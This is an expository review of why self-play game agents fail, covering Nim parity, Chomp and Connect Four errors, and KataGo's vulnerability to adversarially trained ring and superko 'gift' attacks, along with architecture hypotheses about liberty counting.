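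Zhou and Riis call an agent a champion if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, and an expert if it finds the best move in every legal position. A champion may get that result by steering towards positions it knows. Its ignorance of other positions is exploitable only if an opponent can steer the game into them. The five-heap agent found the winning first move with 97.9% confidence, but it was not an expert.

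They also tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, on a chess position built to behave like a variant of Nim. Its policy network gave a probability of 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one. The misleading policy network did little harm here because the search still tried the winning move, the value network rated it correctly, and the search switched to it after three positions.

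### Self-play, the network or the training budget

Zhou and Riis tried to separate the causes with two control experiments. In the first, they replaced both networks with tables that had an entry for every position and left the rest of the training unchanged. On five heaps, the policy table reached about 80% accuracy, roughly twice that of the policy network, so the network accounts for much of the error. But a table can represent parity exactly, and this one was still wrong about a fifth of the time. Those errors must come from self-play's noisy targets, its limited coverage of positions or too little training.

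For the other control, Zhou and Riis gave each player their own heaps, so the best strategy is to take one counter at a time and run out of moves last. The same network learned this within ten iterations. They conclude that parity was the obstacle, but the change also made the game far easier, since taking one counter is always the right move. A better control would have a winning rule about as complex as Nim's that doesn't involve parity.

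*CoEAs on impartial combinatorial games* proves that a co-evolutionary algorithm, in which strategies improve by playing one another, finds an optimal strategy for any impartial game with high probability. For many games, the number of simulated games it needs grows polynomially, or slightly faster, with the number of positions. But in Nim the number of positions grows exponentially with the number of heaps, so this bound is useful only for small boards.

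The small training budget may explain some of the failure. The agents used 50 to 100 simulations per move, compared with AlphaZero's 800, and a single layer of 128 units. At 100 games per iteration, 500 iterations would be only about 50,000 games. Zhou and Riis found that adjusting the settings did little, but they say they did not search exhaustively and do not claim to have proved that the method can't master Nim.

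Riis (2024), in *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks*, argues more generally that a network with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can't play perfectly from every Nim position if it sees only the current position. He shows that a class of simple circuits can do everything such a network does. These circuits, by a classic theorem, cannot compute parity once the input is long enough, unless they grow unreasonably large. He also sketches a proof that adding a search of reasonable length doesn't help.

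The theorem concerns boards that grow without limit, so it does not show that seven heaps are too many. It also does not cover an LSTM that reads the whole board, because Riis's model of such networks allows only a fixed number of steps. Zhou and Riis's agents therefore failed to learn a rule that their network could in principle have represented.

Riis's fix is to also show the network the previous position. If a player has just made all the columns even, the opponent's move flips certain digits in one heap, and the player only has to flip the same digits in another heap, without adding up the whole board. In the example above, the opponent removed the heap of 5 (101 in binary), so the reply had to flip the first and last digits of a heap, which turns 4 (100) into 1 (001).

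He tested this on 20 heaps of up to 15 counters, with a million examples labelled by the rule. The network that saw one position found a winning reply about 8% of the time, close to chance. The network that saw two positions stayed at around 54% for a while and then became almost perfect. Because there was no self-play and no noise in the labels, the one-position result is the best evidence that the network itself can cause the failure. The two-position result is weaker as a solution, because the reply rule only keeps an advantage the player already has and self-play doesn't provide correct labels.

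### Errors against perfect play in Chomp, Connect Four and Hex

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, tested Riis's idea with actual self-play in Chomp, another impartial game. Each move in Chomp removes a square from a grid together with everything below and to the right of it, and the player who takes the top-left square loses. They also trained a version whose policy network received extra labels from a perfect solver, and repeated this in Connect Four. The table gives the share of moves that matched the solver's best moves.

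| Game and test | Standard AlphaZero method | Also sees recent positions | Also learns from solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp 9×10, full games | 61% | 48% | 95% |
| Chomp 9×10, random positions | 50% | 18% | 100% |
| Chomp 10×11, full games | 47% | 46% | 100% |
| Chomp 10×11, random positions | 40% | 29% | 83% |
| Connect Four, full games | 79% | not run | 85% |
| Connect Four, random positions | 59% | not run | 77% |

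The recent positions didn't help. Kong and colleagues suggest the reason is that a Chomp move, unlike a Nim move, changes a whole region of the board and leaves no simple local trace to copy. Solver labels helped a great deal with the network and search unchanged, so on these boards the network could represent much better play than self-play taught it. But the 10×11 agent that played 60 perfect games out of 60 still missed about one in six of the random positions. The random-position figures are rough because each test used only 34 to 56 positions.

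How badly self-play does probably depends on the particular game. In the games of square Chomp that Kong and colleagues checked, the standard method matched the solver on every winning turn. Square Chomp has an easy strategy, which is to leave two equal arms and then copy the opponent's moves. Zhou and Riis argue that the trouble with Nim extends to all impartial games, because every position in such a game is provably equivalent to a single Nim heap. But a single heap is trivial to play, and parity becomes difficult only when a game splits into several independent parts.

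Kong and colleagues also measured the noise in the labels. In Connect Four, the standard agent went on to win from 117 of the 814 positions that were lost in theory, so 14% of these positions would have received the wrong label even at the end of training. In 9×10 Chomp the figure was only 3%, but it leaves out winning positions that the player went on to lose. The agent made 313 mistakes from winning positions in games with 1,287 positions in total. Each mistake gave the opponent a winning position too, and only one player could win the game, so one of the two positions must have received the wrong label. One wrong label can account for at most two mistakes, so at least 157 positions, or 12% of the total, must have been mislabelled.

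Kong and colleagues' Connect Four agent usually made its first mistake within the first two moves. That can't be a general limit of self-play, because the agent in *AlphaZero-Inspired Game Learning* (2022), trained by self-play without tree search, won 91% of its games as first player against a near-perfect program. With search added only for the matches, it won nearly all of them. The solver that Kong and colleagues used ranks faster wins higher, so some of their agent's later mistakes may only have delayed a win.

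A different remedy is to stop learning values from the results of games. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, trained a value network on the target

$$y(s) = \max_a \big[R(s,a) - V(f(s,a))\big],$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the position after move $a$, $R$ is the result if that move ends the game, and $V$ is the network's current estimate. The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. A blunder twenty moves later no longer affects the label, although an error in $V$ does.

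Judged against perfect solvers in Connect Four and 7×7 Hex, this method's values were more accurate than AlphaZero's at any search budget from 32 to 512 simulations. AlphaZero's values improved with more search, as one would expect if better play made the results less noisy. The new agent looked only one move ahead, but it nearly matched the strongest AlphaZero version in Connect Four, with an average score of −0.09 on a scale from −1 to +1, and clearly beat it in Hex, scoring +0.38. In Othello and 9×9 Go, it lost to a published AlphaZero-style program that used search, but that program played better with the new agent's values.

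Boige and colleagues did not test Nim, where this remedy might not be enough. A losing position gets the right target only if the network correctly evaluates every position that can follow it, and on the seven-heap board there can be more than 40 of them.

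## Cyclic groups in Go: positions self-play seldom reaches

KataGo's best-known weakness is much narrower than that of the Nim agents, which made mistakes all over the board. It misjudges cyclic groups, large connected groups of stones that close into a ring, so badly that an opponent can capture one and win the game. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that exploited this. As far as they know, nobody had done so before, though enthusiasts and professionals had been playing against KataGo for three years.

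### Training the adversary

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of the strongest KataGo network of the time. They could run that network on any position but did not use its parameters. The adversary began as a random network with six blocks of layers, compared with KataGo's forty. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. As in Timbers and colleagues' attack on AlphaZero, its search sampled the victim's replies from the victim's own policy network.

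The opponents also became stronger in stages, as they had in that attack. The adversary first played early versions of KataGo that didn't use search, and moved on to a later version each time its win rate passed 50%. Once it could beat the strongest network without search, Wang and colleagues raised KataGo's search in stages to 131,072 visits per move.

The first training run produced an adversary whose trick was unrelated to rings. It secured one corner, scattered a few stones across the rest of the board, which KataGo controlled, and passed. KataGo passed too, which ended the game. Two humans would agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them. The computer rules KataGo had trained with leave such stones on the board, and because of them much of KataGo's territory did not count. This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took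 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

KataGo won three games in a sample of 250 of these games, but in every game its value network put its chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the games looked very different from anything in KataGo's self-play. The adversary's value network had trained on such games, and it predicted a 98.6% chance of winning on average, close to its actual win rate of 98.8%. A neural network can therefore evaluate these positions if it has trained on them.

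Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The first adversary lost every game against the patched program. They trained a new adversary the same way against the patched program, and it learned to capture cyclic groups, which are stones connected in a ring.

Training the second adversary took about 2,220 GPU-days on V100s, or 14% of the roughly 15,900 that Wang and colleagues estimate for KataGo. The adversary played about a million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million. Most of the computation went to KataGo's own deep search late in the adversary's training. A version from partway through, trained with 7.6% as much computation as KataGo, already won 94% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

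The finished adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search and 95.7% of 1,052 games against it at 4,096 visits. KataGo is far stronger than any human at 4,096 visits. The adversary also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched program at that setting, so it was not exploiting a side effect of the patch. Deeper search by KataGo lowered the adversary's win rate, but the adversary still won most games at ten million visits.

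### How the adversary captures a ring

An expert Go player on the team annotated a game in which the adversary, playing White, beat KataGo at 1,600 visits. White opened so poorly that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. On move 20 White began a square of four stones in one quarter of the board, a group that a good player would consider dead. Elsewhere White played close to the edges and let KataGo take the centre.

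From move 74 White used the "dead" stones as bait. KataGo surrounded them with stones that joined into a ring, and White surrounded the ring over the next hundred moves or so. Just before move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with a move that, in the annotator's view, even someone who had played for a few months might find. It played elsewhere, and the ring was lost after White's move 189. The game went on for another 109 moves.

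In games like this, KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence for almost the whole game. Often it detects the danger only one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues compared its forecasts with the actual results and found that the errors stayed well above those in self-play until 40 to 50 moves before the end.

At around 220 million training steps, the adversary was attacking large groups with few liberties, whatever their shape. This worked against KataGo without search but almost never at 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps, it relied mainly on rings. It builds them only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger, the only sizes on which it wins.

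As the adversary specialised in this way, its win rate against one very early version of KataGo fell. The annotator found no sign that this weak version was responding to the trap. When it was ahead, it made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of these moves happened to save the group.

### People and other programs

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to play the same way without a computer. He set up a small group as bait, let the program encircle it, surrounded the encircling stones, and secured the capture before the program responded. He also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

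Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the online server KGS, a version of KataGo that the team did not run. He also won after giving it nine handicap stones, which are extra stones placed before the first move. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. He also beat KataGo and another free program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 search visits per move. According to Gleave and colleagues, other players have since used the method against the programs Sai and Fine Art.

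The trained adversary did less well against programs it had not trained on. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. These win rates are low, but the best humans almost never beat either program. The adversary was also handicapped because its look-ahead still predicted KataGo's replies instead of those of the program it was playing.

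Wu, KataGo's author, gave the networks of Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo test positions containing rings, and all three misjudged them as badly as KataGo did. Different playing styles may make a ring easier or harder to provoke, but Wu thinks the adversary's win rates against other programs are low mainly because it was tailored to KataGo. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) later trained a Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, and it lost to the same kind of attack. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent of identical strength and reasoning gives an agent little reason to explore.

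The adversary plays Go like a novice. A member of the team who was new to the game beat it by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. Wang and colleagues also let the public play it on KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games it had a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

Elo ratings can't represent the resulting cycle, in which KataGo beats human players, its adversary beats KataGo, and human players beat the adversary. The adversary's 97.3% score would put it about 620 Elo points above KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at 512 visits is rated about 4,500, more than 600 points above the top human. Together, the two gaps would put the adversary over 1,200 points above the world's best human player.

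One weakness in this evidence is that the adversary's look-ahead modeled its human opponents as KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped the adversary much, because it already did poorly against other versions of KataGo.

### Self-play error and exploitability

In self-play, both players follow the same policy, so training corrects mistakes in the positions that policy reaches. But exploitability depends on how the policy plays in every position an opponent could bring about. A standard bound from reinforcement learning theory relates mistakes in self-play positions to exploitability.

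Let $\pi$ be the victim's policy, and let $\delta(s)$ be the average cost of its move in position $s$, measured by how far the result under perfect play drops. A best move costs 0, and a move that turns a won position into a lost one costs 2, on the scale from −1 to +1. Let $\mu_\pi(s)$ be the average number of times per game that the victim has to move in position $s$ when it plays a copy of itself. In an average self-play game, its mistakes cost

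$$\varepsilon = \sum_s \mu_\pi(s)\,\delta(s).$$

Now let the victim play some opponent $\alpha$, and write $\mu_\alpha(s)$ for how often it has to move in $s$ in those games. The perfect-play value of the position starts at the value of the game and ends at the actual result. The victim's moves can only lower it, by $\delta(s)$ each on average, and the opponent's moves can only raise it or leave it alone. The victim therefore falls short of the value of the game by at most

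$$\sum_s \mu_\alpha(s)\,\delta(s) \;\le\; C_\alpha\,\varepsilon, \qquad C_\alpha = \max_s \frac{\mu_\alpha(s)}{\mu_\pi(s)}.$$

The factor $C_\alpha$ measures the mismatch between the positions self-play reaches and those that arise against the opponent. It is 1 when the opponent plays exactly like the victim, and it grows without limit as the opponent steers towards positions that self-play rarely reaches. If the opponent can bring about a position that self-play never reaches, the bound guarantees nothing.

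Suppose a ring arises in one self-play game in a thousand, and the victim then always loses a game it was winning. It loses an average of 0.002 points per self-play game this way, which is easy to miss among its other mistakes. Against an adversary that produces a ring in 97 games out of 100, it loses an average of 1.94 points per game, 970 times as much.

Self-play may not correct the error even in the few games where a cyclic group appears. The opponent is a copy that also rates the ring as safe, so it may never try to capture it. The side with the doomed ring then often wins, and that result trains the value network to rate the ring as safe. The Nim and Chomp agents had the same problem with wrong labels. The argument that self-play finds any easy weakness assumes that one of the two copies can detect it.

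The bound is only an upper limit, because a network may play well in positions it has never met. Wang and colleagues tested simple opponents that play strangely. One placed random stones near the edge, one played in a spiral, one played at random anywhere, and one mirrored KataGo's moves across the diagonal. These games must have looked nothing like self-play, yet the patched KataGo won almost all of them, even without search. So the rarity of rings can't be the whole explanation, and KataGo's general way of judging groups must also fail on rings. Wu believes that the network counts a ring's liberties more than once, and he is over 70% confident that network design and scarce data together are the main cause.

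### How often rings arise

Wu estimates that large rings occur naturally in under 0.1% of games, not counting those that are already safe for some other reason. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are so common that the network handles them well.

Wu's evidence comes mostly from human play. In top professional tournaments, a notable cyclic group appears only every few years and is usually reported in the Go news. This is an estimate from experience, and KataGo's self-play could produce rings more or less often than professionals do. If 0.1% of KataGo's 57 million games contained rings, that would be 57,000 games, so the network might have trained on a fair number of them. But training reduces the average error over all positions, and learning a more complicated way of counting for one game in a thousand lowers that average only slightly.

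A change to KataGo's training gave better evidence. In December 2022 Wu began starting about 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring on the board, and the share soon grew to a few tenths of a percent. He had spent hours adding contrasting examples by hand, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. Two months later the network's predictions had changed greatly in many of these positions and were still improving. Wu infers that rings must have been much rarer than a few tenths of a percent before the change, since otherwise the network would already have learned from them.

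I find this inference reasonable but not airtight, because the seeded games differed from ordinary ones in more than their number.

Wu chose positions that exposed the network's misjudgements. Natural rings may have taught the network less even when they occurred, particularly if neither copy attacked them. The experiment shows that a tiny share of the right games is enough to start the learning, although new adversaries later beat the retrained networks too.

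### Common and rare positions in smaller games

In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) measured how unevenly self-play visits a game's positions. They trained AlphaZero-style agents of many sizes on Connect Four, checkers, Pentago (a five-in-a-row game with rotating boards) and Oware (a game of sowing and capturing seeds). They ranked the positions by how often the agents reached them.

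The frequencies of positions followed Zipf's law. The $n$th most common position came up roughly in proportion to $1/n^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0.75 and 1.05 depending on the game. If $\alpha$ is 1, the thousandth most common position comes up a thousandth as often as the most common one. Most positions the agents met in training appeared only once.

Random play produces a similar curve, so the pattern seems to come mainly from how games branch. Other researchers have found it in human chess and Go openings. Neumann and Gros did not test Go, but self-play in Go is probably uneven in the same way.

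They also compared the Connect Four value networks with a perfect solver. The networks' errors grew steadily as positions became rarer, even though the rarer positions were easier. Rare positions tend to come late in the game, when little is left to calculate, and the solver's computing time fell exponentially with rank. The networks' accuracy depended more on how often a position occurred than on how difficult it was. KataGo's trouble with rings fits this pattern, since a beginner can see the danger to a ring.

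The comparison has limits because almost every position in the middle of a Go game is unique. A network learns about such positions from similar ones, so the relevant frequency is that of the whole class. Neumann and Gros acknowledge that single positions are an imperfect proxy for what a network learns.

A larger network does not necessarily learn rarer positions better. In Connect Four, larger networks predicted results better, but in checkers and Oware, playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Both games remove pieces, so many games end in the same few nearly empty boards, which search can solve easily. The larger Oware networks predicted these endings better and the openings worse, and late in training the largest one forgot part of what it had learned about openings.

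Neumann and Gros suggest that the agent learns endings at the expense of openings because the result of an ending never changes, while the value of an opening shifts as the agent improves. They call this explanation hypothetical, and removing late positions from training did not solve the problem. They also note that Go games end with many stones on the board, so there is no reason to expect the same decline in KataGo. Still, the result shows that extra capacity can go to positions that matter little for winning.

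Changing the mix of training positions may help more. Neumann and Gros cite a chess study by Anian Ruoss and colleagues, who trained networks on annotated human games. Sampling every position equally led to better results on puzzles than sampling positions as often as humans had reached them.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues found a second weakness in KataGo, which doesn't involve rings. They took an early version of Wang and colleagues' adversary, from before it had learned to build rings, and trained it further against KataGo's strongest network from the end of 2023. After training with 6% as much computing power as KataGo's training had used, the adversary won 91% of its games against KataGo at 512 visits.

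The attack relies on a rule against endless repetition. Under the version called positional superko, no move may recreate an earlier position of the whole board. The attack goes as follows:

1. KataGo has one stone in a confined space and, for no good reason, adds a second beside it.
2. The adversary captures both by playing a single stone.
3. KataGo needs to capture that stone in return, but doing so would leave the board exactly as it was before step 1, so the rule forbids it.
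4. Without the recapture, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life, and KataGo loses the game.

Tseng and colleagues call the gift strange, because it would gain KataGo nothing even if the recapture were legal. KataGo also had the information it needed, since its training varied the repetition rule from game to game, and the network's inputs showed which version applied and which moves it forbade.

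David Wu's best guess is that the network overgeneralises. The shape in which KataGo makes its gift is fairly common in real games, but the moves usually come in a different order and the gift does no harm. Which repetition rule is used almost never affects the right move. Wu found that the network's raw predictions for the gift positions did not change with the rule, which suggests that the network had learned to ignore the rule there.

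Rings and gifts are alike under the bound, because self-play seldom reaches positions where either one decides the game. But a large ring looks unusual, while a gift position looks like many harmless ones from training. A check for unfamiliar positions might therefore catch the ring and miss the gift. The gift attack is easier to stop with search, because the whole mistake plays out within two or three moves. Its win rate falls faster than that of the ring attacks as KataGo searches more.

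## Ladders and liberty counting in Go: how much the network architecture explains

Rarity explains only part of KataGo's trouble with rings. Wu suspects that much of the rest comes from the network's architecture, the way its layers pass information to each other. Go programs also misread ladders, often the first tactic a beginner learns, and this older and better-known weakness seemed to have the same source.

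### How a ladder works

A group with only one liberty is in atari, so the opponent can capture it on the next move. Suppose Black puts a white stone in atari. White can try to escape by adding a stone on the last liberty, which gives the pair two liberties. Black fills one of them, and the pair is in atari again. As this repeats, the white stones form a diagonal staircase across the board.

Each player has only one sensible move at every step, so the result depends on what the ladder runs into. If it reaches the edge of the board, Black captures the white chain. If it reaches another white stone, the chain connects to it, gains liberties and escapes, usually leaving Black with a string of weak stones. A single stone twelve lines away therefore decides whether starting the ladder is a good move or a serious mistake, even though the ladder takes 24 white extensions and about as many black replies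 to get there. Human players check this by following the diagonal by eye.

Wang and colleagues, drawing largely on conversations with Wu, report that programs of many designs struggle to tell when a ladder works. The mistakes are most common early in training and with little search, but they still occur with thousands of visits per move. Leela Zero was known among players for them. ELF OpenGo never mastered ladders either, according to Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. (This Wu is Tai-Lin Wu, not KataGo's author.)

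Scarce data can't explain the weakness with ladders, though it may explain the one with rings. Ju and colleagues collected 1,655,000 ladder positions from a million games between strong online players. That averages more than one per game, although a single ladder may have supplied several positions.

### How far information travels through the layers

KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all use convolutional networks. Each layer has a set of channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every point on the board. In a 3×3 convolution, each new number depends only on the numbers at the same point and its eight neighbours in the previous layer. A layer uses the same weights all over the board, so what the network learns about a shape in one corner also applies in the others. But the weights differ between layers, so each layer has to learn its part separately.

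After $L$ convolutional layers with 3×3 filters, the number at a point can depend on a square of $(2L+1)\times(2L+1)$ points around it. Nine layers let the centre point depend on the whole 19×19 board, and 18 layers connect opposite corners. The standard AlphaZero block contains two such layers, so 40 blocks could carry information across 80 lines, more than four times the width of the board.

Distance alone therefore can't explain why a deep network misreads ladders. Ladders are hard because every layer along the way has to pass on the right information. To judge a ladder, the network has to follow a diagonal path, notice any stone on or beside it, and bring the result back to where the ladder starts. If one layer fails to do this, the other layers' computation is wasted. As with parity in Nim, training gives little reward for a partly learned procedure.

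KataGo avoids this problem with a hand-written program that reads ladders before the network runs and gives the network an extra input showing which stones the opponent can capture this way. Wang and colleagues consider the ladder problem solved in KataGo, but they point out that the remedy works only for weaknesses that developers know about and can program a solution for. They themselves learned of the weakness with rings only after training their adversary.

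KataGo's inputs also mark the groups that have one, two or three liberties, because other programs sometimes missed that a very large group was about to be captured. The network has to compute larger liberty counts itself.

Another remedy is global pooling, which takes the average and maximum of a channel over the whole board and feeds the results back to every point, so information can cross the board in one step. This helps with facts about the whole board, such as which player is ahead, but much less with counting one group's liberties, because an average or maximum over the board does not show which stones belong to which group.

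### Counting liberties on a ring

Wu's hypothesis concerns a way of counting liberties that a convolutional network could easily learn. In each layer, every stone passes a partial count to its neighbours in the same group, and the counts grow as they travel. Let $a_i$ be the number of liberties next to stone $i$, and assume for simplicity that no two stones share a liberty. The count that stone $i$ sends to its neighbour $j$ is

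$$m_{i\to j} \leftarrow a_i + \sum_{k\neq j} m_{k\to i},$$

where $k$ runs over the other neighbours of $i$ in the group. A stone's estimate for the whole group is its own liberties plus all the counts that have arrived. All counts start at zero.

In a row of five stones with 1, 0, 1, 0 and 2 liberties, the counts passed from left to right are 1, 1, 2 and 2. The last stone adds its own 2 and gets the correct total, 4. The middle stone receives 1 from the left and 2 from the right, adds its own 1, and also gets 4. The method works for any group shaped like a tree because there is only one path between any two stones, so each stone counts each liberty once.

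On a ring, the counts never reach an end. The table uses a ring of sixteen stones in which every fourth stone has one liberty and the others have none, so the group has four liberties. It tracks the estimate at a stone halfway between two stones that have liberties. In the last column, an enemy stone replaces the stone on the opposite side of the ring, which has no liberties of its own.

| Layers | Estimate, ring intact | Estimate, ring broken |
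|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 32 | 16 | 4 |
| 80 | 40 | 4 |

After eight layers, both estimates are right. In later layers, the counts on the intact ring keep circulating in both directions and add the same four liberties again on every lap. Stopping after eight layers would be a poor solution, because the end stone of a sixteen-stone row needs 15 layers to receive the full count.

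If the enemy stones around this ring have seven liberties and the ring has four, the ring's owner is losing the race to capture first. A network that estimates 40 liberties for the ring would evaluate the race as an easy win and give no priority to defending the ring, which fits KataGo's behaviour in the games it lost.

To count correctly, the network would have to attach information to each count about where it came from or which part of the ring it had already covered. This takes more of the network's capacity, and Wu argues that it isn't worth learning for such a rare shape. Small rings don't need this information because a few layers are enough to recognise the whole shape.

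The arithmetic above greatly simplifies a real network, which does many other things in the same layers and does not need exact numbers. Nobody has yet shown that KataGo's weights contain this procedure. In the online discussion where Wu explained his idea, someone who had studied Leela Zero's policy network said that a group looking into a related liberty-counting problem had made little progress.

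The liberty version of the hypothesis does not easily explain why KataGo often recognises the danger only one move before the capture. By the last few moves the ring has three liberties or fewer, so KataGo's inputs already mark it as short of liberties, yet the network still rates it as safe. The network may also miscount eyes. If it passed eye counts around the ring in the same way as liberties, it would count one eye as two, and the ring would look permanently safe. Wu's hand-made training positions varied the number of eyes as well as the number of liberties, but no published experiment separates the two effects.

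A direct test would be to give a network the exact number of liberties of every group as an input, which an ordinary program can easily calculate. If the network still misjudged ring-shaped groups, miscounting liberties could not be the whole problem.

### Breaking the ring

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from small edits to the board. Wu took many positions that KataGo misjudged and changed them so that the surrounding group no longer linked back to itself, while the inner group stayed surrounded. KataGo consistently stopped misjudging them, whether most of the surrounding group's liberties lay outside it or between it and the inner group. This answered a commenter who doubted the hypothesis because KataGo solves other problems with liberties inside a group.

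Wang and colleagues made three pairs of similar positions: one by hand, one from a game a team member played against KataGo, and one based on a game by their adversary. They broke the ring or left it incomplete by changing the colour of one stone or two adjacent stones, or by moving one stone by one point. The edits did not change the best move or who was ahead. Yet in the first two pairs, where the ring was already lost, many versions of KataGo rated the two positions very differently.

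These edits are stronger evidence than the games. A game against the adversary is strange in many ways, and any of them might have caused the network's errors. The two positions in each edited pair are almost equally strange, so the closed ring is the most likely cause of the difference in the network's response.

Wang and colleagues then compared the values in the network's channels for the two positions. The values were similar at layer 25 of about 40, but at layer 26 a few of the 256 channels differed sharply over the entire board. The same channels stood out in all three pairs, though more faintly in the third, where the ring was safe. These channels did not stand out when the researchers changed a stone in a position whose ring was already broken.

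The same channels also differed between the original network and a later one that had trained on games seeded with rings. Across nine versions of KataGo, training on rings hardly changed the early layers and had its clearest effects from about layer 21 onwards. Wang and colleagues therefore caution that the channels at layer 26 may not be the underlying cause of the problem.

These channels are probably not the liberty counter in Wu's hypothesis. A count that passes from stone to stone should differ mainly along the ring, but these channels differ at every point of the board, and their sign depends on whose turn it is. That looks more like a judgment of who is winning, which KataGo's global pooling could spread across the board. If so, the counting error happened in earlier layers. To show that the channels cause the misjudgement, researchers would have to change their values and see whether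 the evaluation changes. Wang and colleagues suggest intervening on these channels.

### A network without convolutions

All the programs known to lose to the ring attack used convolutional networks and learned by AlphaZero-style training. Tseng and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the two by training a Go program with a vision transformer. In each layer of a transformer, a mechanism called attention calculates how relevant every point is to every other point and mixes their information accordingly, so information can cross the board in a single layer instead of passing from neighbour to neighbour. Wu had said he didn't know whether such a network would do better.

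The transformer had 16 layers and learned only from games against itself, so it could not inherit mistakes from a convolutional program. Training took 563 GPU-days. The program is strong but needs a lot of search. The team's web page, *Vision transformer*, estimates that at 32,768 visits per move it is about as strong as the best professionals and just short of superhuman. At 65,536 visits it beat the professional Yilun Yang. It lost its first game against another professional, Ryan Li, after a complicated corner opening that other programs had also handled badly. It won a rematch in which Li agreed to avoid that opening.

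The original adversary against KataGo won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, without any retraining. That is a low rate, but the adversary is weak enough that amateurs beat it. After further training against the transformer, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11×11. Pelrine, who had learned the attack on KataGo, used a ring to beat the transformer in a game without computer help.

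Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness, so they suspect self-play. Their experiment shows that a program can have the weakness without convolutions, but not that convolutions made no difference in KataGo, because two networks can make the same mistake for different reasons. The researchers also don't rule out that a much deeper transformer, or a different design, would solve the problem.

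Another reason for caution is that the transformer was weak for the amount of training it had, and a weaker network may misjudge rings simply because it misjudges many things. KataGo's strongest network had about 28 times as much training, but the first version of KataGo was already stronger than ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero after 513 GPU-days.

Attention doesn't make liberty counting easy either. It lets the network compare two distant stones directly, but whether they belong to the same group depends on the stones between them. A transformer can combine these connections in larger steps than a convolutional network can, but it still needs several layers. Self-play also gives it the same weak incentive to handle ring-shaped groups correctly.

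### A hybrid of convolution and attention

Ju and colleagues tested a mixture of both designs, called ResTNet, which places attention blocks between ordinary convolutional blocks. They first trained small versions by self-play on a 9×9 board and tested them against four KataGo networks. A network of six convolutional blocks won 54.6% of its games, and one of six attention blocks won 39.9%. The best mixture, which repeated two convolutional blocks and one attention block, won 60.8%. The order of the blocks also mattered. A network whose only attention blocks were the first and last won 43.9%. They infer that a Go network has to recognise local patterns before it can combine distant ones.

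For the 19×19 board, they compared a network of ten convolutional blocks with a ten-block mixture. To save computation, they trained both on a million human games instead of by self-play. They then started games from 24 positions in which the adversary had already formed a ring against KataGo, and the adversary played each position 30 times against each network. To test ladders, they froze each network and trained a small additional output to predict whether the stones would escape.

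| Test on the 19×19 board | Convolution only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against four KataGo networks | 53.6% | 60.9% |
| Games in which the ring attack succeeded | 70.4% | 23.9% |
| Average squared error in predicting who owns the ring | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Ladder outcomes predicted correctly | 59.2% | 80.0% |

Each prediction lies between −1 and +1, and the truth is one of the two ends, so a completely confident mistake has a squared error of 4. A network that always answered 0, expressing complete uncertainty, would have an error of 1, so the hybrid's average of 1.07 is no better than that. If most of its predictions were confident, however, 1.07 would mean that it was wrong about roughly a quarter of the rings and right about the rest. This is probably what happened, because it matches the share of games the hybrid lost.

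The comparison is good evidence that architecture matters, because both networks learned from the same games and neither had special training on rings. The adversary's success fell by two thirds, and the ladder result also supports this conclusion. However, the hybrid misjudged one ladder in five, and a hand-written ladder reader would get those right.

The defence against rings is less certain. Ju and colleagues used an adversary trained against KataGo and do not report training a new one against the hybrid. Retraining can matter a great deal, since the pure transformer's loss rate rose from 2.5% to 78% when the adversary was retrained, although the two figures come from different search settings. The 720 games against each network also came from only 24 starting positions, so they give less information than 720 independent games would.

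### Architecture and training data together

Architecture affects how badly a network misjudges rings, but the training games may matter more. Wang and colleagues compared convolutional networks with 18, 40 and 60 blocks, all of which learned from KataGo's games after the training run began to include positions with rings. For the same amount of data, they became more resistant to the original adversary at roughly the same rate. If depth were the main limit, the 60-block network should have improved faster.

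The architecture and self-play hypotheses could both be true. Another participant in the discussion with Wu described how they could combine. A network might be unable to recognise rings in general but able to learn to be careful about them in the top left corner. If the adversary then moved its ring to another corner, the network would learn to be careful there and forget the first corner. It would cycle like the StarCraft agents and never learn the general rule of treating a ring like any other group.

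This is only a thought experiment, and a convolutional network applies the same weights across the board, so it would have to use clues such as the nearby edges to tell corners apart. But the example shows why a poor architecture could make self-play's other problems worse, since a network that learned the general rule after a few examples would have nothing to cycle through.

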